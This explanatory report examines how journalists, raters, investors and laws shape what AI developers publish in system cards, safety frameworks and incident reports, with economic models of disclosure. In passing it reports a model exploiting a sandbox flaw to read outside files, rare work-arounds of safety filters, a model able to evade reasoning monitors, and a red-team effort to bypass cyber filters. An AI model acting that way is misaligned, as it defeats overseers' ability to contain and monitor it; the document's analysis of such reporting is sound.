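# How public pressure and regulation shape what AI developers report about safety

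## What AI developers publish about safety and who presses them to

AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train large general-purpose models. Those whose models are among the most capable are called frontier developers. Developers publish documents about their models' dangers and the precautions they take, covering test results, safeguards, internal rules and accidents. This reporting was voluntary at first. The European Union and California have since made parts of it compulsory, but developers still run most of the tests, choose which results to publish and write the text.

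Journalists, litigants, rating organisations, government buyers, legislators, regulators and investors all have some influence over what AI developers publish about safety. Observers disagree about whether their pressure makes the reports more truthful.

### The documents

AI developers write their own system cards, safety frameworks and incident reports. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is published with a new model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a standing policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer will test for and what it will do if a model has them. An incident report describes a particular event, such as a model breaking out of a test environment or a customer using it in an attack.

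Most safety frameworks set capability thresholds. A threshold describes something a model might become able to do, such as giving a person with an undergraduate science degree significant help in making a biological weapon. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold, the framework requires stronger security and safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) identifies twelve companies with a published framework. Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, and eight name conditions under which the company would halt development of a model. All twelve provide for later changes.

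System cards then use the framework's terms. In February 2026, the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) treated a coding model as "High" in cybersecurity, the level at which OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out. Seven months later, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported OpenAI's first broadly released model at "Critical", the next level up, where the framework requires safeguards even inside the company.

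Incident reports are less uniform. US state laws require large developers to notify authorities of "critical safety incidents." Developers also publish accounts voluntarily. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic listed misuse it had disrupted, including a domestic surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Smaller events may appear only as a paragraph in a system card.

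### A system card from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is typical of the current form. The two are versions of one model. Fable is for the general public and has extra filters on biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted organisations and has some of those filters relaxed. The card is more than 200 pages long and opens with a four-page summary.

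| Part of the card | Pages | What Anthropic examines | One of its findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework evaluations | 31 | Whether the model crosses thresholds in the company's safety framework | Past the first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, short of the second |
| Cyber | 14 | Skill at attacking software, and the filters against it | 245 working exploits in 250 attempts on flaws in an older version of the Firefox browser |
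| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Replies to harmful and to innocent requests | Somewhat more undesirable replies to single harmful requests than recent Claude models gave |
| Agentic safety | 13 | Conduct when the model acts through tools, such as a browser | Anthropic's best result so far on an outside test of hidden malicious instructions |
| Alignment | 49 | Whether the model deceives, oversteps or evades oversight | Rare cases of working around safety filters |
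| Model welfare | 27 | Whether and how the model's own situation might matter to it | A mildly positive view of its circumstances |
| Capabilities | 40 | Coding, mathematics, science, office work | Ahead of its predecessors on most tests |

All these parts are built from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. In the simplest kind, Anthropic sent the model harmful requests from sixteen policy areas in seven languages and measured the share of replies that did not further the harm. Other evaluations depend on people, such as the panel of specialists who worked through weapons scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2.

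Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house, and outside firms ran some of the others. Trajectory Labs, for example, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get past Fable's cybersecurity filters. It got no working exploit from Fable alone, but in four sessions, a weaker model completed one using material from Fable.

The card is also only an update. Anthropic publishes its overall judgement of risk in a separate report, which covers all its models and appears on its own schedule. In the August 2026 edition, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The September card repeats the new rating and describes another incident, in which an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, and read files outside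 it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

Few people read these cards in full. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, published earlier in the year, had 319 pages, and even a blogger who reviews every new card admits in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that at some point you have to "skip over various things". Most readers will know a card only from its summary or from a number quoted by a journalist.

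### Results before and after safeguards

A developer can run the same evaluation on a model before and after adding safeguards, which gives a pre-mitigation result and a post-mitigation result. These safeguards include training the model to refuse, standing instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation (the system prompt), and separate filters that block dangerous exchanges.

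Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should report test results from both before and after they add safeguards, because either result alone can mislead. For example, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may score low on a test of whether it can help design a weapon, even though it still has knowledge that a user could get by bypassing the refusals. The pre-mitigation score shows that knowledge but exaggerates what an ordinary user can get. Policymakers need the pre-mitigation score to judge how bad a failure of the safeguards would be, and the post-mitigation score to judge how well the safeguards work. Bowen and colleagues reviewed leading developers' disclosures and found that companies rarely tested both versions and that many results were too vague to inform policy.

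The September card shows how much the choice can matter. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 did worse than Anthropic's previous release, Claude Opus 5, giving harmless replies to 94.67% of harmful requests against 96.34%. On the consumer site claude.ai, where the system prompt applies, Fable 5.1 did better, scoring 99.53% against 98.54%. Anthropic published both pairs of figures. If it had published only the second, it could have truthfully reported an improvement.

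Neither pair is a clean comparison of "before" and "after". The model had already been trained to refuse when Anthropic took the first measurement, and the production filters were off for both. A test on a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse, comes closer to a true pre-mitigation test. Anthropic took several of its weapons scores from such a version because refusals had been lowering the results. OpenAI runs its main tests of harmful conversations with refusal training in place and system-level safeguards off. A percentage in a system card is hard to interpret without knowing which safeguards were running.

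### From a research proposal to law

The main steps took seven years:

- **January 2019:** Researchers propose the model card.
- **July 2023:** Seven US companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- **May 2024:** Sixteen companies from several countries make further commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- **July 2025:** The European Union publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary route to showing compliance with its AI Act.
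- **January 2026:** California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, takes effect.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) so that buyers and regulators could compare models and, in particular, see whether a model worked equally well for different groups of people. Their nine headings included intended use, training data and ethical considerations. Developers later added tests for weapons knowledge and loss of control as they began to worry about these risks.

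The promise to publish dates from 2023, when the companies agreed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports were to cover "the safety evaluations conducted", including those for dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". They were also to describe significant limitations, societal risks such as bias, and what adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) had shown about the model's "fitness for deployment".

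Several later disputes depend on this wording. The promise sets no deadline, so a company that publishes weeks after a release can say it kept the promise. "Within scope" restricts it to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the promise covers almost every leading model since then, but if it means the date of each release, a model that only matches its rivals is exempt. The companies also intended the commitments to last only "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", which gives a developer some room to argue that the new laws have replaced them. Fortune (2023) noted at the time that the pledges left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

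At Seoul the emphasis moved from system cards to safety frameworks. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, each company promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Each would also "provide public transparency on the implementation" of its commitments, except where it judged that openness would add to the dangers or give away commercial secrets, and that this harm would be out of proportion to what society gained. The companies agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing their risks, so a company can meet this commitment by saying that they do not.

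Companies that signed the Seoul commitments also agreed that if their approach evolves, "organisations will provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". Critics can hold a developer to this standard if it quietly loosens its own framework.

Only some of the sixteen original signatories complied. Ten appear in METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks, but IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu do not.

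### Who can press a developer, and with what

Journalists and rating organisations can put pressure on AI developers only through their reputations. Reporters can compare what a company releases with what it promised. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quoted Google's White House pledge after the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card. Reporters can also publish the fact that a company didn't answer their questions. Public ratings grade several developers on the same criteria, so a company with a thin report looks bad next to a competitor with a full one. Neither journalists nor rating organisations can force a company to publish anything, so their influence depends on whether customers, employees or politicians take notice.

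Investors and government buyers can use money to press developers for disclosure. A government agency can make a system card or a particular test a condition of a contract and reject suppliers that refuse. An investor can sell its holdings or demand better terms. But investors want rather different information from what a system card contains. Allison-Hope and Wallace argue that benchmark scores help researchers and customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors, who need to know a company's main risks and who is accountable for them. Both have a stake in the matter because Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that has drafted disclosure recommendations of this kind, and Allison-Hope consults for it.

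Someone who sues an AI developer can win damages and, in the United States, can obtain internal documents through the court, including test results that the company never published. The threat of a lawsuit makes concealment riskier, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep damaging findings, and frank descriptions of them, out of public documents.

Legislators can make a company's voluntary safety commitments legally binding. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, so a company that breaks its own policy can also be breaking the law. Regulators apply such laws and, depending on their powers, can demand information, impose fines or keep a product off the market. Anthropic now maintains a separate compliance framework for the Californian and European rules and cites it throughout the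 September card.

Governments can also restrict access to a model without changing what its developer reports about safety. According to the software vendor Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive. The system card stayed online, and access to the models returned on 1 July.

### What pressure can change

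A developer under pressure has three decisions to make about a report, and outsiders can affect each of them separately.

The first choice for developers is whether to publish a safety document, and how soon. This is the easiest choice for outsiders to check, because they can see whether the document is available on the day a model is released.

The second is what to measure. Developers replace their tests all the time, often for good technical reasons. A test that every model passes can no longer be used to compare them, and Anthropic dropped one cybersecurity benchmark from the September card for this reason. It also replaced its test of political influence campaigns with a broader one that counts partial help as a failure. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI dropped two tests of hidden instructions because recent models had mastered them. But a company that wanted to please its critics or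 obscure an awkward trend would make the same kind of change. Replacing tests also makes it harder to compare results over time, and OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores in older cards directly with the new ones.

The third decision is how to describe the result, including which finding goes first. OpenAI opened the Astra card with seven numbered points. In four, it reports that the model is safer, more robust or better aligned than its predecessor. In the fifth, it reports that the model has become harder to monitor through its written reasoning and could evade OpenAI's monitors under adversarial conditions. Developers can also change the wording after publication. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and removed a chart comparing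 models "to reduce confusion". Readers know of these edits because OpenAI listed them in a change log at the top of the page.

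## Four views of what outside pressure does to safety reporting

Some observers think outside pressure brings out information that companies would otherwise withhold. Others think companies respond by learning to look safe, or to keep quiet about bad results. Still others doubt it matters much, because they think a company's customers and its own priorities explain most of what it publishes.

More than one of these views can be right. Critics might force a company to publish its first system card, then respond to that card in a way that leads the company to leave things out of the next one.

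### Pressure gets information published

Organisations that rate developers on transparency hold this view, and so do the people who designed California's approach to regulation. They start from the fact that developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a scorecard of what major AI companies disclose, expects that measuring and comparing companies will lead some of them to change and will help everyone else who is pressing for change.

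*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, makes its case from the history of other industries. It recounts that from the 1960s to the 1980s, energy companies predicted global warming well (it puts the accuracy of ExxonMobil's models at 63% to 83%) while publicly stressing how uncertain the science was. If independent assessors had examined the companies' research, governments would have had better evidence to act on. In the tobacco industry, the information came out through lawsuits, after the harm to public health.

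Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies should publish their safety practices and that someone independent should check their claims, a combination they call "trust but verify". They do not think publication alone is enough, because tobacco companies distorted public understanding even when evidence was available. They also argue that careful companies would benefit, because published and verified safety practices would protect them in court, while companies with poor practices would be the most exposed.

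*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as this idea turned into law. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies gain powers to check that evidence. A legislature may lock in bad rules if it acts early, or act too late if it waits. The paper presents disclosure laws as a way out of this dilemma because they produce the evidence that later laws will need.

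The economist Grossman (1981) made a more general argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. He asked what a seller who can stay silent but cannot lie will voluntarily reveal. He imagined a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller foresees this and labels every box correctly.

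The same reasoning applies to safety reports. Suppose developers' models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer knows its own score. Publishing the score costs nothing, and anyone can check it. If a developer doesn't publish, the public assumes its score is the average among all the developers that don't.

If no developer publishes, the public assumes that each of them scores 50. Every developer above 50 then does better by publishing. Once they have, the silent developers all score between 0 and 50, so the public assumes that each of them scores 25. Now everyone above 25 wants to publish, which lowers the average of the rest to 12.5. Each round halves the range of scores among the silent developers, and after seven rounds only those below 1 remain. Economists call this process unravelling. It ends when every developer has published except one with a score of zero,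 which gains nothing by publishing.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman with many pieces of data about a product. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when data is withheld, the buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Milgrom suggested that the model also fits a regulated firm dealing with its regulator.

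In these models, buyers' suspicion is enough to get the seller to speak, without anyone forcing it to. Outside pressure can be understood as organised suspicion. A reporter who asks why a system card is missing draws attention to the company's silence, and a rater who gives no points for a missing report treats the company as a suspicious buyer would.

The result depends on several conditions, though:

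- **Checking:** Buyers can weigh a diamond, but, as Grossman points out, they can't easily check a doctor's claim to be the best in the world. A developer's score on a named public test resembles the diamond's weight. A statement that a new model is the company's safest yet is closer to the doctor's claim.
- **Cost:** Publishing has to be free, or nearly so.
- **Knowledge:** The public has to know that the company has the information. Otherwise, as *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) puts it in a review of this literature, silence becomes "indistinguishable from ignorance".

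The last condition is a serious problem for AI, because a developer can choose not to run a test. Suppose half of the developers in the example never tested their models, and the public can't tell which. The untested models would score 50 on average, so silence is no longer such a bad sign. The public's estimate of a silent developer's score settles at about 41. Developers that ran the test and scored below 41 then do better by staying silent, because the public can't distinguish them from developers that never ran it. About two fifths of the developers with a result withhold it.

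Grossman used his result to question the need for disclosure laws. If sellers cannot lie and buyers can check every claim for free, a law requiring disclosure adds nothing. People who want such laws for AI therefore have to believe that one of these conditions fails. "Trust but verify" takes this view and proposes legal remedies. Independent assessors would make claims checkable, and a duty to publish test results would make it harder for a company to withhold them by claiming ignorance.

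### Pressure rewards the appearance of safety

Pressure can also get reports published without making anyone safer. Scholl (2022) named this worry in *Safetywashing*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 1 July. He modelled the word on "greenwashing", which means making a company or product look kinder to the environment than it is. His example was the oil company Chevron, which spent little on its small butterfly preserve and many millions on advertisements about the butterflies. He expected more people to present their projects as helpful to AI safety when they were not, as the field attracted more money and attention.

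Scholl did not claim that safetywashing always involves deceit or does no good. Hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels probably help the environment slightly, and some of the people who put them up sincerely care. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the word more narrowly in a later paper, also called *Safetywashing*, applying it to gains in general capability that developers present as progress in safety.

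Journalists, customers and legislators can see that a company has a safety team, a framework and a long system card, but it is much harder for them to see whether the team can delay a release or whether the framework has ever changed a decision. If they reward what they can see, a company gets most of the benefit from the visible part of safety and has less reason to do the rest. It can also choose the meaning of "safety" that suits it, for example by reporting at length on polite refusals and briefly on loss of control.

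Sociologists have studied decoupling in schools, hospitals and companies since the 1970s. An organisation decouples when it adopts the policies and offices that outsiders expect of a responsible organisation but carries on its daily work much as before. This can happen without anyone lying. The people who write the policy may believe in it, but colleagues elsewhere have deadlines to meet, and managers avoid checking too closely whether practice matches the policy.

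*Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) applies a similar argument to research. AI companies do a large share of all safety research, and Hiscott argues that the profit motive may influence which risks they study and which findings they release. She compares this to the tobacco industry, which for decades paid for studies that cast doubt on the harms of smoking. On this view, a request for more evidence can benefit a company that produces most of the evidence.

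A company can improve its safety figures by reporting true results selectively. Suppose a developer's model has a true safety score of 70. The developer runs five equally good tests, and each result differs from the true score by a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The five results will typically be about 64, 67, 70, 73 and 76. If the developer publishes only the 76, it gains about 6 points without changing the model or using an unsound test.

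The more tests a developer runs, the more the best result overstates the true score. The best of two results is on average about 3 points too high, and the best of twenty about 9 points. If pressure makes a high score more valuable, developers have more reason to run extra tests and report the best result.

Selective reporting distorts comparisons more than individual scores. A competitor whose model has a true score of 74, and which publishes the average of its five tests, will usually appear less safe than the developer that published a 76, although the competitor's model is safer. A developer can also appear to improve by about 6 points by publishing its only test one year and the best of five the next, even if its model is no safer.

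Milgrom's paper addresses this argument with a second version of his model, in which the buyer has time for only a few of the salesman's many pieces of data. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, as the critics would expect, but the buyer knows how many pieces there are and assumes that the missing ones are no better than the worst of those reported. Similarly, a reader who knew that a developer had run five tests could avoid being misled by subtracting 6 points from the best result, though some information would still be lost.

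Readers of system cards are rarely in that position, because they don't know how many tests the developer ran. Milgrom left this case for others to study. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a series of later papers, which found that senders no longer disclose everything when the public is unsure how much evidence they have and they cannot prove that they have no more. Long reports don't solve this, because the developer still chooses the few results that go into the summary.

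People who put more faith in pressure can answer that commitments made for appearance sometimes become binding. If a company publishes a safety framework for show, critics can still quote it, and in California the state can enforce it. The disagreement is partly about time. A framework that changes nothing in its first year could constrain the company in its third, or the company could rewrite it before then.

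### Pressure punishes candour

A company that looks for problems in its models and publishes them gives journalists, competitors and plaintiffs much more material to use against it than a company that doesn't look or doesn't publish. People who hold this view worry that critics mostly punish the companies that disclose the most, and that all developers are learning to disclose less as a result.

Economists have a standard model of disclosure, which Verrecchia proposed in 1983 and Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) set out in *Random Disclosure Costs*. In this model, a firm loses something whenever it discloses information. The cost may come from verifying the information, from litigation, or from what regulators, consumers or competitors do with it. The firm discloses if its value minus this cost is at least as high as the value the public assigns to a silent firm.

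The cost of publishing stops the unravelling in the earlier example before it is complete. Let c be that cost, in points on the same scale from 0 to 100, and let t be the score at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. Developers scoring below t stay silent, so the public assigns them their average score, t/2. A developer with score t gets t − c if it publishes and t/2 if it does not. These are equal when t = 2c.

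| Cost of publishing | Who stays silent | What the public assumes about a silent developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody above 0 | 0 |
| 10 | The fifth of developers below 20 | 10 |
| 30 | The three fifths below 60 | 30 |
| 50 or more | Everyone | 50 |

When publishing safety information becomes more burdensome, developers have less reason to publish. Staying silent also looks less bad, because safer developers join the silent group and raise its average safety.

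In the same model, pressure can also increase disclosure. Suppose that a developer loses 30 points by publishing, but that critics, customers or a regulator take 20 points from any developer that stays silent. Only the difference of 10 points affects the decision, and the silent share falls from three fifths to one fifth. Much of the dispute over whether pressure brings out or suppresses information therefore depends on whether outsiders punish bad news more heavily than silence.

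If all developers face the same fixed cost of reporting, the silent ones are always the least safe, so the public is right to distrust them. The complaint that pressure silences honest companies makes more sense if costs differ between companies in ways the public cannot see, a case that Bertomeu and colleagues add. For example, one developer may face a lawsuit in which any admission would hurt it, while another has patient investors and little to fear.

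Suppose that half of the developers pay nothing to publish and the other half pay 30, and that the public can't tell which are which. The public's estimate of a silent developer's score then settles at about 21. Developers that pay 30 publish only if they score above 51, while those that pay nothing publish if they score above 21. Developers in the second group that score below 21 stay silent because the public can't distinguish them from those kept silent by the cost. As a result, 36% of developers are silent, compared with 30% if every developer paid the average cost of 15. Some silent developers are fairly safe, and much safer than some of those that publish.

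Differences in the cost of disclosure also explain why some companies volunteer bad news. Bertomeu and colleagues found that companies issued many disappointing forecasts of their own earnings, which a model with one fixed cost would rule out. Likewise, a developer may publish an embarrassing test result because the cost of disclosure is low for that company at that moment, and other developers with the same result may have kept it private.

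Two further results from this literature bear on system cards. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson 2001) reports that Verrecchia later showed that firms withhold less when their information is more precise, because withholding precise information hurts them more. If safety tests are crude, developers lose less by keeping the results to themselves. Zhu, in lecture slides on Verrecchia's 1983 paper, notes that the cost of disclosure may fall with time, which lowers the threshold for publishing. A developer that would lose too much by publishing a system card on launch day, when competitors and reporters are watching most closely, might publish it a few weeks later.

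Competitors can make a developer worse off for publishing a safety warning, even without criticising anyone. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer that has verified evidence of a dangerous capability in its own model. If it publishes a warning, defenders can protect themselves, for example by patching software. But a competitor may conclude that the developer is ahead and speed up its own research. The competitor's faster research hurts technically advanced developers the most, because they have a lead to lose.

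In Ding's numerical example, a third of developers with such evidence would publish it if the competitor never reacted. But the competitor speeds up after 61% of warnings, so only 18% of the advanced developers, whose findings matter most, warn the public, compared with 28% of the others.

Ding then raises the reward for publishing, which could stand for good publicity, legal protection or a subsidy. The shares that publish rise to 33% and 50%. Outside pressure therefore produces more warnings, but the competitor now speeds up every time, and the risk of an accident is 0.08 percentage points higher than if nobody could publish warnings. With the smaller reward, it was 0.02 points lower. Adding a confidential channel to defenders works better in the example. At the smaller reward, 31% of advanced developers and 33% of the others report their findings in public or in private, and the risk falls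 by 0.16 points.

These numbers illustrate a mechanism, and Ding did not estimate them from the behaviour of real companies. The model also leaves out journalists and plaintiffs. It supports the claim that developers may withhold true findings because of what others will do with them, but the cause in the model is competition, so gentler press coverage would not help.

A developer that expects punishment for bad results can also stop looking for them. This is attractive because, as the earlier example of untested models shows, a company that never ran a test can stay silent without hiding anything. People who think pressure punishes candour regard this as the most harmful outcome, because then even the developer does not know about the danger. They usually propose making honesty less risky, through confidential reporting or legal protection for companies that report their own failures, and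 criticising companies more for silence than for bad news.

### Outside pressure explains little

AI developers publish very different amounts about safety, even though they face many of the same journalists, raters and legislators. People who doubt that outsiders influence this reporting argue that if the pressure is similar, the differences must come from the companies themselves.

One view is that developers publish the safety information their buyers need. A bank that builds a service on another company's model has to satisfy its own auditors, so it asks for documents before it signs a contract, whereas someone who uses a free chatbot does not. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* fits this view. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored higher than those that sell to consumers, while five of the most prominent developers clustered in the middle, as if they wanted to avoid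 a low score but saw no benefit in a high one. If so, a public campaign that doesn't affect sales will have little effect on what developers report.

Another view is that a company's safety reporting depends on its own priorities rather than on outside pressure. Founders who worry about catastrophic risk hire people who share that worry, and these employees want to study dangerous behaviour in AI models and publish what they find, even without outside critics. A company whose leaders think the risks are exaggerated will publish the minimum, however much press attention it gets.

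Marketing can be a reason to publish even bad news. A developer that says its model is too dangerous for general release also implies that the model is very capable. Ding recounts a case from April 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and started a project to help defenders fix the flaws. The chief executive of OpenAI, a direct competitor, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". He had his own reasons to say so, but the warning may have been accurate and useful to defenders as well as good for business.

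Hiscott describes a political version of this argument. By stressing how serious and difficult the risks are, company leaders may present themselves as the only people able to manage them. If regulators accept this and rely on the companies for guidance, the industry gains influence over its own oversight. Hiscott calls this interpretation cynical and offers it as one possibility.

These arguments suggest that the effect of pressure is hard to measure. If a company publishes long reports because it cares a great deal about safety, the reports will attract critics by giving them something to discuss. An observer would then find that the companies under the most scrutiny disclose the most, although the scrutiny caused none of the disclosure. Timing can also mislead. If a developer always meant to publish a system card three weeks after launch, and a newspaper complains in the second week, the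 complaint will appear to have forced the card's release.

This view can explain almost anything after the fact, because whether or not a company publishes, its choice can be attributed to its priorities. The influence of outsiders is also hard to separate from that of customers and leaders. The bank asks for documents partly because its regulator would object if it did not, and a founder's interest in safety may come partly from years of public argument about it. The view is testable only when it rules something out. For example, it implies that if criticism rose suddenly but a company's customers and leadership stayed the same, its reports should change little.

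### Where the views give different predictions

Some events fit several of the views. If a company publishes a missing system card after bad press, the card could be a victory for transparency, an empty gesture, or something the company was going to publish anyway. Telling these apart requires looking at what the card contains, what the company does with its next model, and how companies that received no such criticism behave. The views differ most clearly on seven questions of fact.

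| Question | If pressure gets information published | If pressure rewards appearances | If pressure punishes candour | If pressure explains little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does public criticism get missing safety reports published? | Yes, and the reports are informative | Yes, but the reports are thin | Sometimes, but developers disclose less in the next one | Only if the company already planned to publish |
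| Do developers measure what critics complain about? | Yes, including where they expect to do badly | Yes, with tests they expect to do well on | They avoid tests that could produce bad headlines | They choose tests to suit their products and research |
| Do better published results mean safer models? | Mostly | Scores improve faster than safety does | The average looks good because bad results are missing | Results follow the company's own investment in safety |
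| Do developers announce weaker commitments as openly as new ones? | Yes, if outsiders are watching | No, they publicise the new ones and play down the weaker ones | No, and they make vaguer promises next time | It varies with the company's culture |
| Do developers pay a price for publishing bad news? | Less than they would pay for silence | Little, if they present it well | More than they would pay for silence | Little, and some gain customers |
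| Do legal duties make reports more accurate? | Yes, if someone checks them | They produce more documents and little change in practice | Only if the law protects companies that report their own failures | They add little to what customers already demand |
| Can outside evaluators correct what developers report? | Yes, if they have enough access | Only if the developer doesn't choose the tests and the results | Only if developers don't respond by sharing less with them | Only at companies that want the scrutiny |

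## Does public criticism get safety reports published?

Developers have sometimes published a missing safety report soon after public criticism, but criticism has seldom led them to add detail to a thin one. The evidence comes from a few disputes in 2025 and from two rating projects that have scored many of the same companies more than once.

### Three models released without a report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a public "preview" in late March 2025, without a model card. When Fortune asked about this, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, said on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google still had not published a report, and Fortune ran Nolan and Kahn's article about the missing report. Google had also not told them whether the British or American government's AI institute had tested the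 model, although it had given the British institute earlier versions of Gemini.

Google published the card about three weeks after the model. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported on 17 April, in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, that it was six pages long. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" because it left out important results, such as those from attempts to trick the model into giving bioweapon instructions. He suspected that Google had either not finished its safety tests or decided to hold back the results until all its users had the model. Google replied that it was "inaccurate" to say it had broken its commitments. It promised a more detailed technical report with the final version of the model, and said it would publish one full safety report per model family. Google did publish the longer report,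 and British lawmakers also criticized the company in a letter.

Google promised the card a week before Fortune's article, so it may have planned to publish it anyway. But it made that promise in reply to a reporter, and the card appeared about a week after the article, so press attention may have prompted it. Criticism had less visible effect on what Google disclosed. Later that year, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave Google one of the five points for information about Gemini 2.5's risks. Google still had not named the outside parties it hired to evaluate those risks.

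OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and said it would not write one. It called GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model", because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks. On one reading, the White House commitments exempt such models. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an earlier model. Tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, though not enough to prevent its release. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that without a report, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1's risks were still below the level that would prevent release.

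In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. For *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) asked xAI whether a system card existed or would be published, but xAI did not reply. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, wrote on the social network X that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless".

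By November, xAI had published a formal safety framework and shared more about how it assesses risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a set of grades from a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The framework had numerical thresholds but covered few kinds of risk and didn't explain what xAI would do if a model crossed a threshold.

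The same magazine covered three missing reports within four months. Google published a short report, OpenAI gave a reason for not publishing, and xAI ignored the question but later released other documents. The companies may have responded differently because they had made different promises. Google could not easily argue that its most capable model fell outside the White House commitments. OpenAI could claim an exemption, and xAI had signed only the Seoul commitments. Three cases are too few to establish this explanation.

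Criticism seems to have less effect when a report exists but is thin. Critics also faulted Meta's model card for Llama 4, which was about as short as Google's. Meta had still not published a technical report on the model when the transparency researchers reviewed it later in 2025.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Ratings are a better test than individual disputes because raters ask many companies the same questions. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project of researchers at Stanford and other universities, lists 100 pieces of information and gives a company one point for each that it makes public. Most of the points have little to do with safety. In 2025, 34 were for information about the resources used to build a model, such as data and energy, 30 were for the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 were for its distribution and use.

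| Edition | Companies | Where the information came from | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The raters searched public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies wrote reports for the raters | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies wrote reports, and the raters searched for information on the other six | 40.69 | 95 |

The 2024 edition is the best evidence that outsiders can get companies to publish more. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the same 100 indicators and asked companies to report on each. The average score rose from 37 to about 58. While the raters were asking, companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score, roughly two thirds of the rise.

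Companies do not seem to have needed a bad score in 2023 to prompt them to disclose more, since the eight scored that year later averaged only about one point more than the six newcomers. Bommasani and colleagues compare this with an audit of face-recognition software. The first round of that audit found that three companies' systems worked much better for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, those three had narrowed the gaps considerably, while two companies new to the audit still had large ones. In the transparency index, companies seem to have responded more to a direct request, with publication to follow, than to an earlier bad score. However, the newcomers had also been able to read the 2023 results and prepare.

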